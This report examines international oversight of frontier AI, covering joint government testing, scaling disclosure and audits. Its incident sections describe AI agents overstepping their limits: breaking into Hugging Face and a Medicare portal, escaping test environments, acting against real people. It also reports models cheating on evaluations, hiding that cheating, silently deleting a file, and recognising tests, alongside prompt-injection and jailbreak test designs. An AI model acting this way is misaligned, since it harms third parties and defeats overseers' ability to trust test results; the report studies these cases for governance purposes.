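# Multilateral oversight of frontier AI: continuous evaluation, transparent scaling and independent audit

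## What would international oversight of frontier AI consist of?

International oversight of frontier AI means several countries acting together to check on the companies that build the most capable AI models. No single system does this yet, but parts of one exist: a European law, some national testing institutes, a few private evaluators and a growing number of pledges. Most proposals for going further would have overseers test models throughout their life, make companies disclose how they are scaling up, and send in outsiders to check whether the companies' claims are true.

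### Terms and actors

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) also includes danger in its definition. It defines a frontier system as one that pushes the limits of what AI can do and whose abilities may be enough to threaten things like supply chains, financial systems or the stability of relations between states. Lawmakers need something they can measure before anyone knows what a model can do, so they usually use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. This is a rough proxy, but a company can calculate it in advance.

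A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company or other body that trains frontier models. Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. For instance, a company might commit not to release a model that can give real help to someone building a biological weapon without tighter security and stronger filters. Unless the law requires otherwise, the company writes this policy, decides when a model's capabilities trigger a safeguard, and can rewrite the policy later.

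Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models within the company, including unreleased ones. It is easy to overlook because most people see a model only once it is released. By then, the developer may have used it for months to write code and run experiments, sometimes with weaker safeguards than customers get.

Developers hold nearly all the information an overseer would want. Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and Australia's AI Safety Institute, employ technical staff to study what models can do, but they mostly depend on the companies' cooperation. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work, but there are few of them. In September 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues published a partial list of six outside evaluators, four of which had no publicly known partners. More than two years later, Lawfare's *How Much Power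 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* still described a small pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models.

Unlike testing institutes, regulators can compel developers to cooperate. The clearest example is the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models and decides which of those models pose systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run evaluations, request access to models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The United Nations and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes, operate above the national level, but neither can order a developer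 to give it access.

### Evaluation, disclosure and audit

Evaluators give a model tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. For example, they test whether it can break into a computer system and whether it stays within the limits of a task when nobody has spelled them out. One round of tests before release misses a lot, because a model changes during training, may already be in use inside the company, and can gain new tools after release. Continuous evaluation means repeating the tests during training, during internal use and after release.

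Scaling disclosure means that a developer reports how much compute and capability it plans to add, how much it has added, and what safeguards go with each step. Regulators cannot learn these plans from testing, because they cannot test a model that does not exist yet. A regulator that hears about a much larger model a year ahead, rather than a week, has time to hire staff and prepare tests.

In an independent audit, outsiders check whether the developer's account is true. They compare the company's safety claims and practices with a standard, using non-public information such as records, internal messages and conversations with staff.

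The literature does not always distinguish audits from evaluations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat their "risk evaluations" as equivalent to what other writers call audits of AI systems, but add that developers also need governance audits (of the organisation) and application audits (of particular uses). The overlap is understandable, as an auditor may well rerun a company's tests. But it helps to have separate terms for checking the model and checking the developer, because a model can pass every test while its developer ignores its own rules, and a scrupulous developer can still build a dangerous model.

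Each kind of work fails without the other two. Suppose a company sells one model and is training a much larger one. A government institute tests the model on sale and finds nothing alarming. The result is correct, but it is of little use if the company's engineers are already using an early version of the larger model internally. Unless the company discloses that version, the institute does not know to ask for it.

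A company might disclose a larger model and say that a monitoring system watches everything the model does. The system might watch only a tenth of it, and nobody outside the company can tell until an auditor checks.

Auditors also need capability evaluations and knowledge of the company's plans. Suppose a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can carry out a cyberattack. If nobody has properly measured whether the model can, the requirement never takes effect, and auditors may still find that the company has followed its framework to the letter. Auditors who do not know the company's plans also risk spending their time on precautions meant for last year's model.

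### Why one country is not enough

Discussion of international oversight of frontier AI was mostly theoretical until two incidents in 2026 made it a diplomatic matter. Both involved AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves.

In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs an online repository of AI technology, while trying to cheat on their own evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Stan described it as the first documented case of an autonomous agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's working systems.

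Brando Benifei, who was the European Parliament's rapporteur for the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the affair from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, point out that OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before the public heard. That is weaker evidence, but if the official was right, the Commission knew of the affair before Benifei did.

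Even on that kinder reading, the AI Office depended on what OpenAI chose to tell it. Its powers to demand more began twelve days after the public announcement. In late August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR investigated it from outside. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's report says the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. The testing therefore produced a warning about eight weeks before the public announcement, but the warning stayed within OpenAI, which was running the test. Constantin adds that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames, which was internal.

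A later episode suggests that a legal duty to report does not ensure that companies formally report incidents either. The AI Act requires companies to tell the AI Office about "serious incidents" without undue delay. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. The company, which decides first whether to report, can therefore disagree in good faith with the regulator about whether an incident must be reported.

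The Australian case is simpler and probably more relevant to most governments. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the next day. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information.

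The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach at the United Nations General Assembly on 23 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). OpenAI apologised, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it conceded that it should have handled its response better and offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments identify and disclose such events. It also said that the agent ran on an internal-only model without the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). A check just before public release would therefore not have prevented the Medicare breach.

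An international arrangement could have shortened the 83 days between the breach and the email. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and a reporting duty would not have helped during that time because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Only closer monitoring of the agent's runs would have shortened that period. A duty to report promptly could have removed most of the remaining 29 days. Australia then took nine days to pass the news from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. An agreed channel between developers and governments would have helped there too.

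Australia had little power to compel action. Its government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. In the meantime, a parliamentary inquiry took evidence in Sydney on 6 October from OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who described new measures to prevent a repeat. Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman did not attend.

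Oversight by the United States alone would cover a good deal of frontier AI, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but not developers in China. Other countries would also depend on Washington's willingness to investigate and to share what it learns. President Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", and Washington opposes international regulation on the ground that it hampers innovation. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, replies that well-made regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends. Having every country legislate and test separately would be difficult because qualified evaluators are scarce.

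### From a research proposal to a leaders' appeal

In 2023, before the incidents, Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of AI developers and outside evaluators to coordinate risk evaluations and develop standards. They argued that too few people were doing the testing, that the testers were not independent or varied enough, and that the incentives were bad. Government guidance at the time, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, helped organisations design their own internal checks but did not deal specifically with frontier AI.

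Gruetzemacher and colleagues also wanted outside evaluators at every level, though who should do the testing is still disputed. Researchers at frontier labs had suggested that developers carry out most capability tests and leave outsiders to study the wider effects on society. This has some merit, because a lab's own staff know the model best and can test it earliest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues remarked that the labs' division of labour could look like an attempt to escape responsibility. The Hugging Face incident lends some support to both positions, because OpenAI's own testing caught the early signs, but OpenAI let the test continue.

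The paper cites a survey of expert opinion in 2023, in which governance specialists considered fifty possible measures and gave the highest priority to risk assessment before deployment and tests for dangerous capabilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues already wanted evaluation to be continuous, and the two breaches in 2026 strengthened their case, since neither began with a product launch.

Not everyone concluded from those events that regulators were the answer. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and said that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he called for defenders everywhere to have broad access to AI, which is different from calling for inspections of the companies that develop it.

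On 21 September, two days before Albanese spoke at the UN, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, joined the president of the European Commission in an appeal led by Finland and Norway. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation with sufficient access. They also ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, meaning checks based on evidence rather than trust. The United States and China did not sign.

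## How does continuous evaluation work, and what have governments tested together?

Evaluators can test a model at five points: during training, before the developer's staff start to use it, before release, after release, and after an update or an incident. The access they need and what they can learn differ at each point.

### From training to incident

Developers save intermediate versions of a model during training. Testing these versions can show that a dangerous skill is emerging, or that the model is learning to cheat, while the developer can still change the training. A reassuring result is weaker evidence, because a half-trained model may fail at something the finished one will do easily. Outsiders would need the saved versions and the training records, which companies guard closely, so developers mostly do this testing themselves. OpenAI, for instance, monitors its models during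 training and internal use, runs a fixed set of tests on them and uses other AI agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Before a company uses a model internally, evaluators have to assess what the model could access as well as what it can do. A coding model that has passwords to the company's servers poses a different risk from the same model in a sealed test environment. Evaluators therefore need the unreleased model and a description of the tools and permissions it will have and how staff will monitor it. An outside check could have prevented the Medicare breach only if it had happened at this stage or earlier. Few outside evaluators get this access. METR had unusually high access when it assessed how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the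 evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Governments have done their best-known testing just before a model's release. In 2024 the British and American institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave the company their findings before it released the model on 22 October. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes this as the first time the two had shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model. They separately tested its biological, cyber and software abilities and its safeguards but, for biology, published only the American results. Pre-release testing requires access to the near-final model, ideally both without safeguards, to measure what it can do, and with them, to measure how much of that the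 public could use.

After a model is released, anyone can pay to use it, or download it if it is open-weight. Evaluators can then see what happens when people connect the model to new tools or find new ways to prompt it. They cannot see how customers use it, because the developer keeps those records. If they find something alarming in an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies that have already been downloaded.

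After an update, evaluators rerun the old tests and look for changes. They may need to do so even when nobody has announced an update. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network (NAAIMES), says that companies hosting the same model can deliver it with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save money. After an incident, investigators need the exact version of the model, its settings and the full logs, or they may be unable to reproduce what happened.

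The tests that give the earliest warnings are thus the hardest for outsiders to run, so an institute that relies on public access can be the last to learn of a problem even if its work is careful.

Frequent testing of dangerous abilities also carries its own risk. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access and started monitoring runs in real time. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations.

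### How fast a result goes out of date

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at it half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models and estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

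At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months, or about 1.8 over three months and about 10 over twelve.

Suppose an institute tests the best model available and finds a horizon of 27 hours. If the trend holds, the best model a year later will manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. An institute that tests again after three months will find a horizon of about 48 hours. With annual testing, the latest result is on average six months old, and the horizon will have roughly tripled since then.

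Progress is less smooth than the formula suggests. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, while that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was about twelve. A test on a fixed date can easily miss such a jump by a few weeks, which is a reason to test whenever there is a new model as well as on fixed dates.

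Cotra, who works at METR, also warned against taking the twelve-hour figure literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a twelvefold range that is wider than a year's growth. An institute that retested every quarter could not have detected a 1.8-fold change with a measurement this imprecise.

The models had become too capable for METR's original test to measure well. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR has since added much longer ones. Continuous evaluation therefore means writing new tests as well as repeating old ones, and people still have to do most of the writing. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on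 Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Some people doubt that the fast trend will last or that it describes real work. A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, contrasts the recent tenfold annual growth with about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. At threefold a year, annual tests would be about as outdated after a year as they now are after six months.

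Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to models. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

If Naam is right, a year-old test of messy research work may be less out of date than METR's trend implies. But models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. Hacking is closer to coding than to research judgement in this respect, since a break-in either works or fails. Overseers would be wise to plan around the faster rate for abilities like hacking.

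### Three joint tests

The International Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. In the weeks before, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had all tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B to see whether they would get the same results.

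Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives scores on two public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. GSM8K consists of primary-school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that can't be answered from the text, to see whether the model makes up an answer.

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) |
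|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gap in maths scores came from differences in the institutes' testing software. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples first, and Singapore and the United States used the same eight. After sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, the institutes traced the gap to how their programs picked out the model's final answer and how long they let the model write. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

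The reading gap had a different cause. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining the instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. No one had made a mistake. The American score is closer to the model's best performance, and the British score reflects what it does with little help. But if a law required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80, the same model would need them in Washington and not in London. Until institutes agree on choices such as how to instruct a model, it is hard to see how mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's results, could work.

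The United States also ran a knowledge test in fourteen languages, and the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The second exercise, published in February 2025, dealt with language. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), which does not list the United States as a participant.

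*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They started from about 700 English prompts and produced more than 6,000 translations. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. A third model judged each answer, and people at the institutes checked its verdicts and overruled it where they disagreed.

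On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The gaps were larger for jailbreaking, where the share of acceptable answers fell to about half in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. But the models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

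The automated judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed because the model had given harmful information after a warning, and the judge had treated the warning as enough. In one case, a user with a lock of a named person's hair asked about running a DNA test on it. The model mentioned legal concerns but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge passed this answer, but the human reviewer failed it. This matters for continuous evaluation because frequent tests with thousands of prompts are affordable only if software does most of the marking.

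Some disagreements had nothing to do with the models and showed that a shared test still needs local knowledge of what counts as harm. Canada's institute marked the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but under Canadian law that copyright had expired in 2016.

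In July 2025 the Network moved on to testing AI agents. It published the results to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The same nine members took part, and the United States was again not listed. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls this the largest test that Network members had run.

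Singapore led the half that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe three kinds of task. In some, the user asks for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent should refuse. In others, the request is innocent but a file the agent opens contains a planted instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent should ignore the instruction and finish the task. In the rest, the request is innocent but carrying it out is risky, as when a user asks the agent to post tweets from a file and one of them contains a password.

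There were 158 tasks in English, and translating them into eight more languages brought the total to around 1,500. The agents used about 1,200 simulated tools, so they could not do any real damage.

Even in their best languages, the two models tested as agents passed only about 57% and 35% of the tasks, whereas the best results in the earlier conversational tests had reached about 99%. UK AISI treats the drop as only a hint that agents are harder to make safe, because the models, topics and amounts of data had also changed. The scoring also lowered the pass rates. An agent failed if it refused an innocent request, and on the innocent but risky tasks it failed if it could not use the tools. The pass rate therefore partly measures competence, so an agent can score badly without being dangerous.

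The automated judges were less reliable here than in the second exercise. One disagreed with human markers on about 23% of the tasks and the other on about 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient. They missed inconsistencies in the long sequences of actions that agents produce.

The UK led the other half, on hacking. Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on the same challenges, starting from the same settings, which each team then varied. One model got worse as they raised the randomness of its output, while the other hardly changed. Raising the limit on how much text an agent could produce from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) led to almost no extra successes.

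More worryingly, the models ran into bugs in the test environment's virtual machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. These bugs can make a model look less capable than it is. They could also distort repeated tests, because a stronger model would probably find a way round them, and evaluators might attribute the whole improvement to new hacking skill.

None of the three exercises was meant to determine whether a particular model was safe. The third aimed to improve testing methods rather than rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), and the published results do not reveal which model got which score. The exercises worked well as an experiment in cooperation, exposing errors that an institute working alone might have missed, including one in Singapore's own results.

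### A new name and written guidance

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met again in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a change of mandate and name, according to the CADE Project's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name drops the word "safety", and the members now describe their purpose as strengthening the science of evaluation.

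Governments have different reasons for taking part. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, aims to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). That agenda is hard to reconcile with bringing China in. A narrower technical mandate may have helped keep the United States involved, since members can agree on how to count errors without agreeing on what to regulate.

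The UK became coordinator for 2026. In February the members published what they had agreed so far, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, and say whether they are measuring a model's best or ordinary performance. The British and American reading scores differed because of this choice. Evaluators should also explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check transcripts for faults, report how uncertain the results are and consider different languages and cultures. Members had not settled how much to publish when a test concerns dangerous abilities, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

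More detailed guidance followed in July, when the Network met in Seoul. NAAIMES explains, for example, how to get the best out of a model without inflating its score. Evaluators should split their questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploring, 70 to 80% for refining prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score only. If they refine prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, they may be measuring how well the prompts fit those questions. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

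The guidance covers only part of what overseers need. It deals with existing automated tests, mainly of what models can do, and leaves out attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It mostly refers readers elsewhere for agents, although agents caused both of the 2026 breaches, and in both the problem was how they behaved. UK AISI reported after Seoul that the next round of guidance would pay particular attention to agents (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

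Individual members have also published papers on the questions left open in February. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible while withholding details such as test questions on biological weapons. France's institute recommends that evaluators with little money start by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision.

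The Network's February and July announcements do not mention a fourth joint test. Vij et al. and Seah et al. published full reports in January 2026, but these covered the 2025 exercises. METR estimates that time horizons have grown more than twentyfold since the agent tests of July 2025, so the lessons about method should have held up better than the scores.

### Repeated testing by a private company

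A private company has come closer than the Network to testing every new model. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results that covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests and runs them on new releases. It keeps the questions private so that they do not end up in training data.

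*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

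OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Rates also differ between models from the same company, so evaluators still have to test each model, whatever its developer's record. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, though Gray Swan dated its reports on them only six days apart.

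InternetUA points out that most public safety data come from the developers' own evaluations, so an outside series that treats every company alike is useful. Keeping the questions private makes them harder for a model to memorise, but it also prevents other evaluators from repeating the test. The Network's members say other evaluators should, in principle, be able to do so. Gray Swan can test only what developers let it use, which for most models is the released version.

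### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that notices a test may behave well only while the test lasts, and OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, one model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

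That number alone does not show that the model behaved differently. Evaluators would also need to know how often it suspects a test during real work. If it suspects one almost everywhere, it has little opportunity to behave badly only in real use. But if it suspects a test in 96% of tests and 5% of real jobs, it can tell them apart very well, so a clean result is weak evidence about what it will do after release.

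Evaluators can make tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data or odd responses from a tool can reveal to a model that it is being tested, and the Network drew a similar lesson from the simulated tools in its third exercise. Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, but NAAIMES warns that a model may be aware of a test without expressing it, and that measuring unexpressed awareness is still an open research problem. Monitoring during internal use helps more because the work is real, but only the developer is in a position to do it.

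Cheating also distorts results, usually in the opposite direction. UK AISI tested five frontier models on hacking tasks in 2026, and all five cheated (Constantin, July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked. A model that finds the answer key scores higher than its skill warrants, while one that behaves well because it has recognised the test looks safer than it is. Running the same test more often corrects neither error. Evaluators have to read the transcripts, and the Network's automated judges did worst on transcripts of long agent runs.

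### Who gets access, and who must act

Institutes in the Network do not all have the same role. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes Kenya's part in the second exercise as "extractive collaboration". Singapore ran the tests on its own platform and built the scoring tools. Kenya marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but did not choose the models or define the measures, and the records do not show that it had the right to repeat the evaluation.

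The label is a little harsh. Singapore ran the main tests for all ten languages, so most participants were in a similar position to Kenya. Both models were open-weight, so Kenya did not need a developer's help to obtain them. Kenya's role also grew in the third exercise, for which it wrote ten fraud tasks and the accompanying tools. But only Australia and Japan ran independent tests in the second exercise, and an institute that cannot rerun a test has to rely on the leader's result.

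The inequality is greater for unreleased models, because developers choose who gets access. Britain and the United States had access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its public release. The Network's joint tests gave no participant, including Kenya, comparable access, because they were not pre-release checks. The AI Office's power to demand access does not extend to the EU's partners in the Network.

The Network's arrangements also don't oblige anyone to act on a result. Its guidance explicitly excludes interpreting results, so it has no common score above which a model counts as dangerous. If every member tested the same unreleased model and found that it could break into a power grid, they could tell the developer and one another, but only a government with a law that allowed it could order a delay to the release.

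## What would developers have to disclose about scaling?

To anticipate a developer's progress, an overseer has to ask how much compute the developer has used and plans to use, how capable its models have become, which safeguards it will have ready at the next level of capability, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. Some of these answers are much easier for an outsider to check than others, and some would be very valuable to competitors.

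### Compute and legal thresholds

A common rule of thumb for training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

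Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of the Llama model that three institutes tested together in 2024:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and this model exceeds that threshold. It is not a frontier model under California's law, which sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, nearly three times the compute used to train this model.

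Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N is the number used per token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would need 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same text. That is below both thresholds, although the model is more than twice as large.

Compute is the easiest of the four disclosures to check. If 20,000 chips each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the 400-billion-parameter model takes about 52 days to train. An auditor with the developer's hardware logs can therefore check the reported compute without seeing the model, though rival states would want stronger technical checks. The total also reveals little to competitors, who cannot tell from it how large the model is or how much text it was trained on. Plans are more sensitive because they show competitors roughly when to expect a bigger model.

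Compute has become a worse guide to capability. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding problems and software rewards the attempts that succeed. Both laws count this second stage towards the total, but it can add a lot of capability with little compute. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a way to improve models with a fraction of total training compute. The 400-billion-parameter model would stay below California's threshold unless its developer used another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for further training, almost twice the compute used in pretraining.

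The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that from April 2024 the best score rose almost twice as fast as before. Developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before they answer at about the same time, but the timing does not prove that these changes caused the faster rise. Better software also lets developers reach the same capability with less compute.

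The thresholds exclude compute used at run time. A developer can let a finished model write out more reasoning, or run many copies of it on one problem, without adding to its training total. This does not always help. In the Network's hacking tests, doubling the amount of text an agent could produce led to almost no extra successes. But where it does help, two models with the same training compute can have substantially different capabilities.

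In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP each, and in many cases far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these include models that advanced the frontier. If McCandlish's figures count everything that California's law counts, some of the world's most capable models are not frontier models under that law.

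Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but that would bring in many weaker models. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for US federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), keeps 10^26 FLOP for now. It would cover only developers that have trained or begun training a model above that threshold and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would have to review the threshold at fixed intervals and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability. The review is essential because a developer that reached the frontier through a series of smaller runs would not be covered, however much it spent.

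### Capability scores and promised safeguards

Developers could report their models' scores on an agreed set of tests. For a released model, this would reveal almost nothing new, because customers can run the tests themselves. Scores for an unreleased model would show competitors how far ahead the developer is, and outside evaluators could check those scores only if the developer gave them access to the model.

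On 4 December, Anthropic published some scores of this kind for three internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, 机器之心 reported.

Promises about safeguards are easier to disclose. A company can say that it will not use a model internally until a monitoring system is running, without explaining how the system works. It should keep the details for a confidential report, since they could help someone get around the safeguards. Such promises are harder to check than to make, because an auditor has to find out whether the safeguard works and whether the model has reached the level at which the company promised to introduce it.

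ARI would make every developer define those levels in terms of test results or model behaviour, and state the conditions under which it would stop development. This would reduce disagreement but not eliminate it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, and could not be sure even with extensive private data.

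### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

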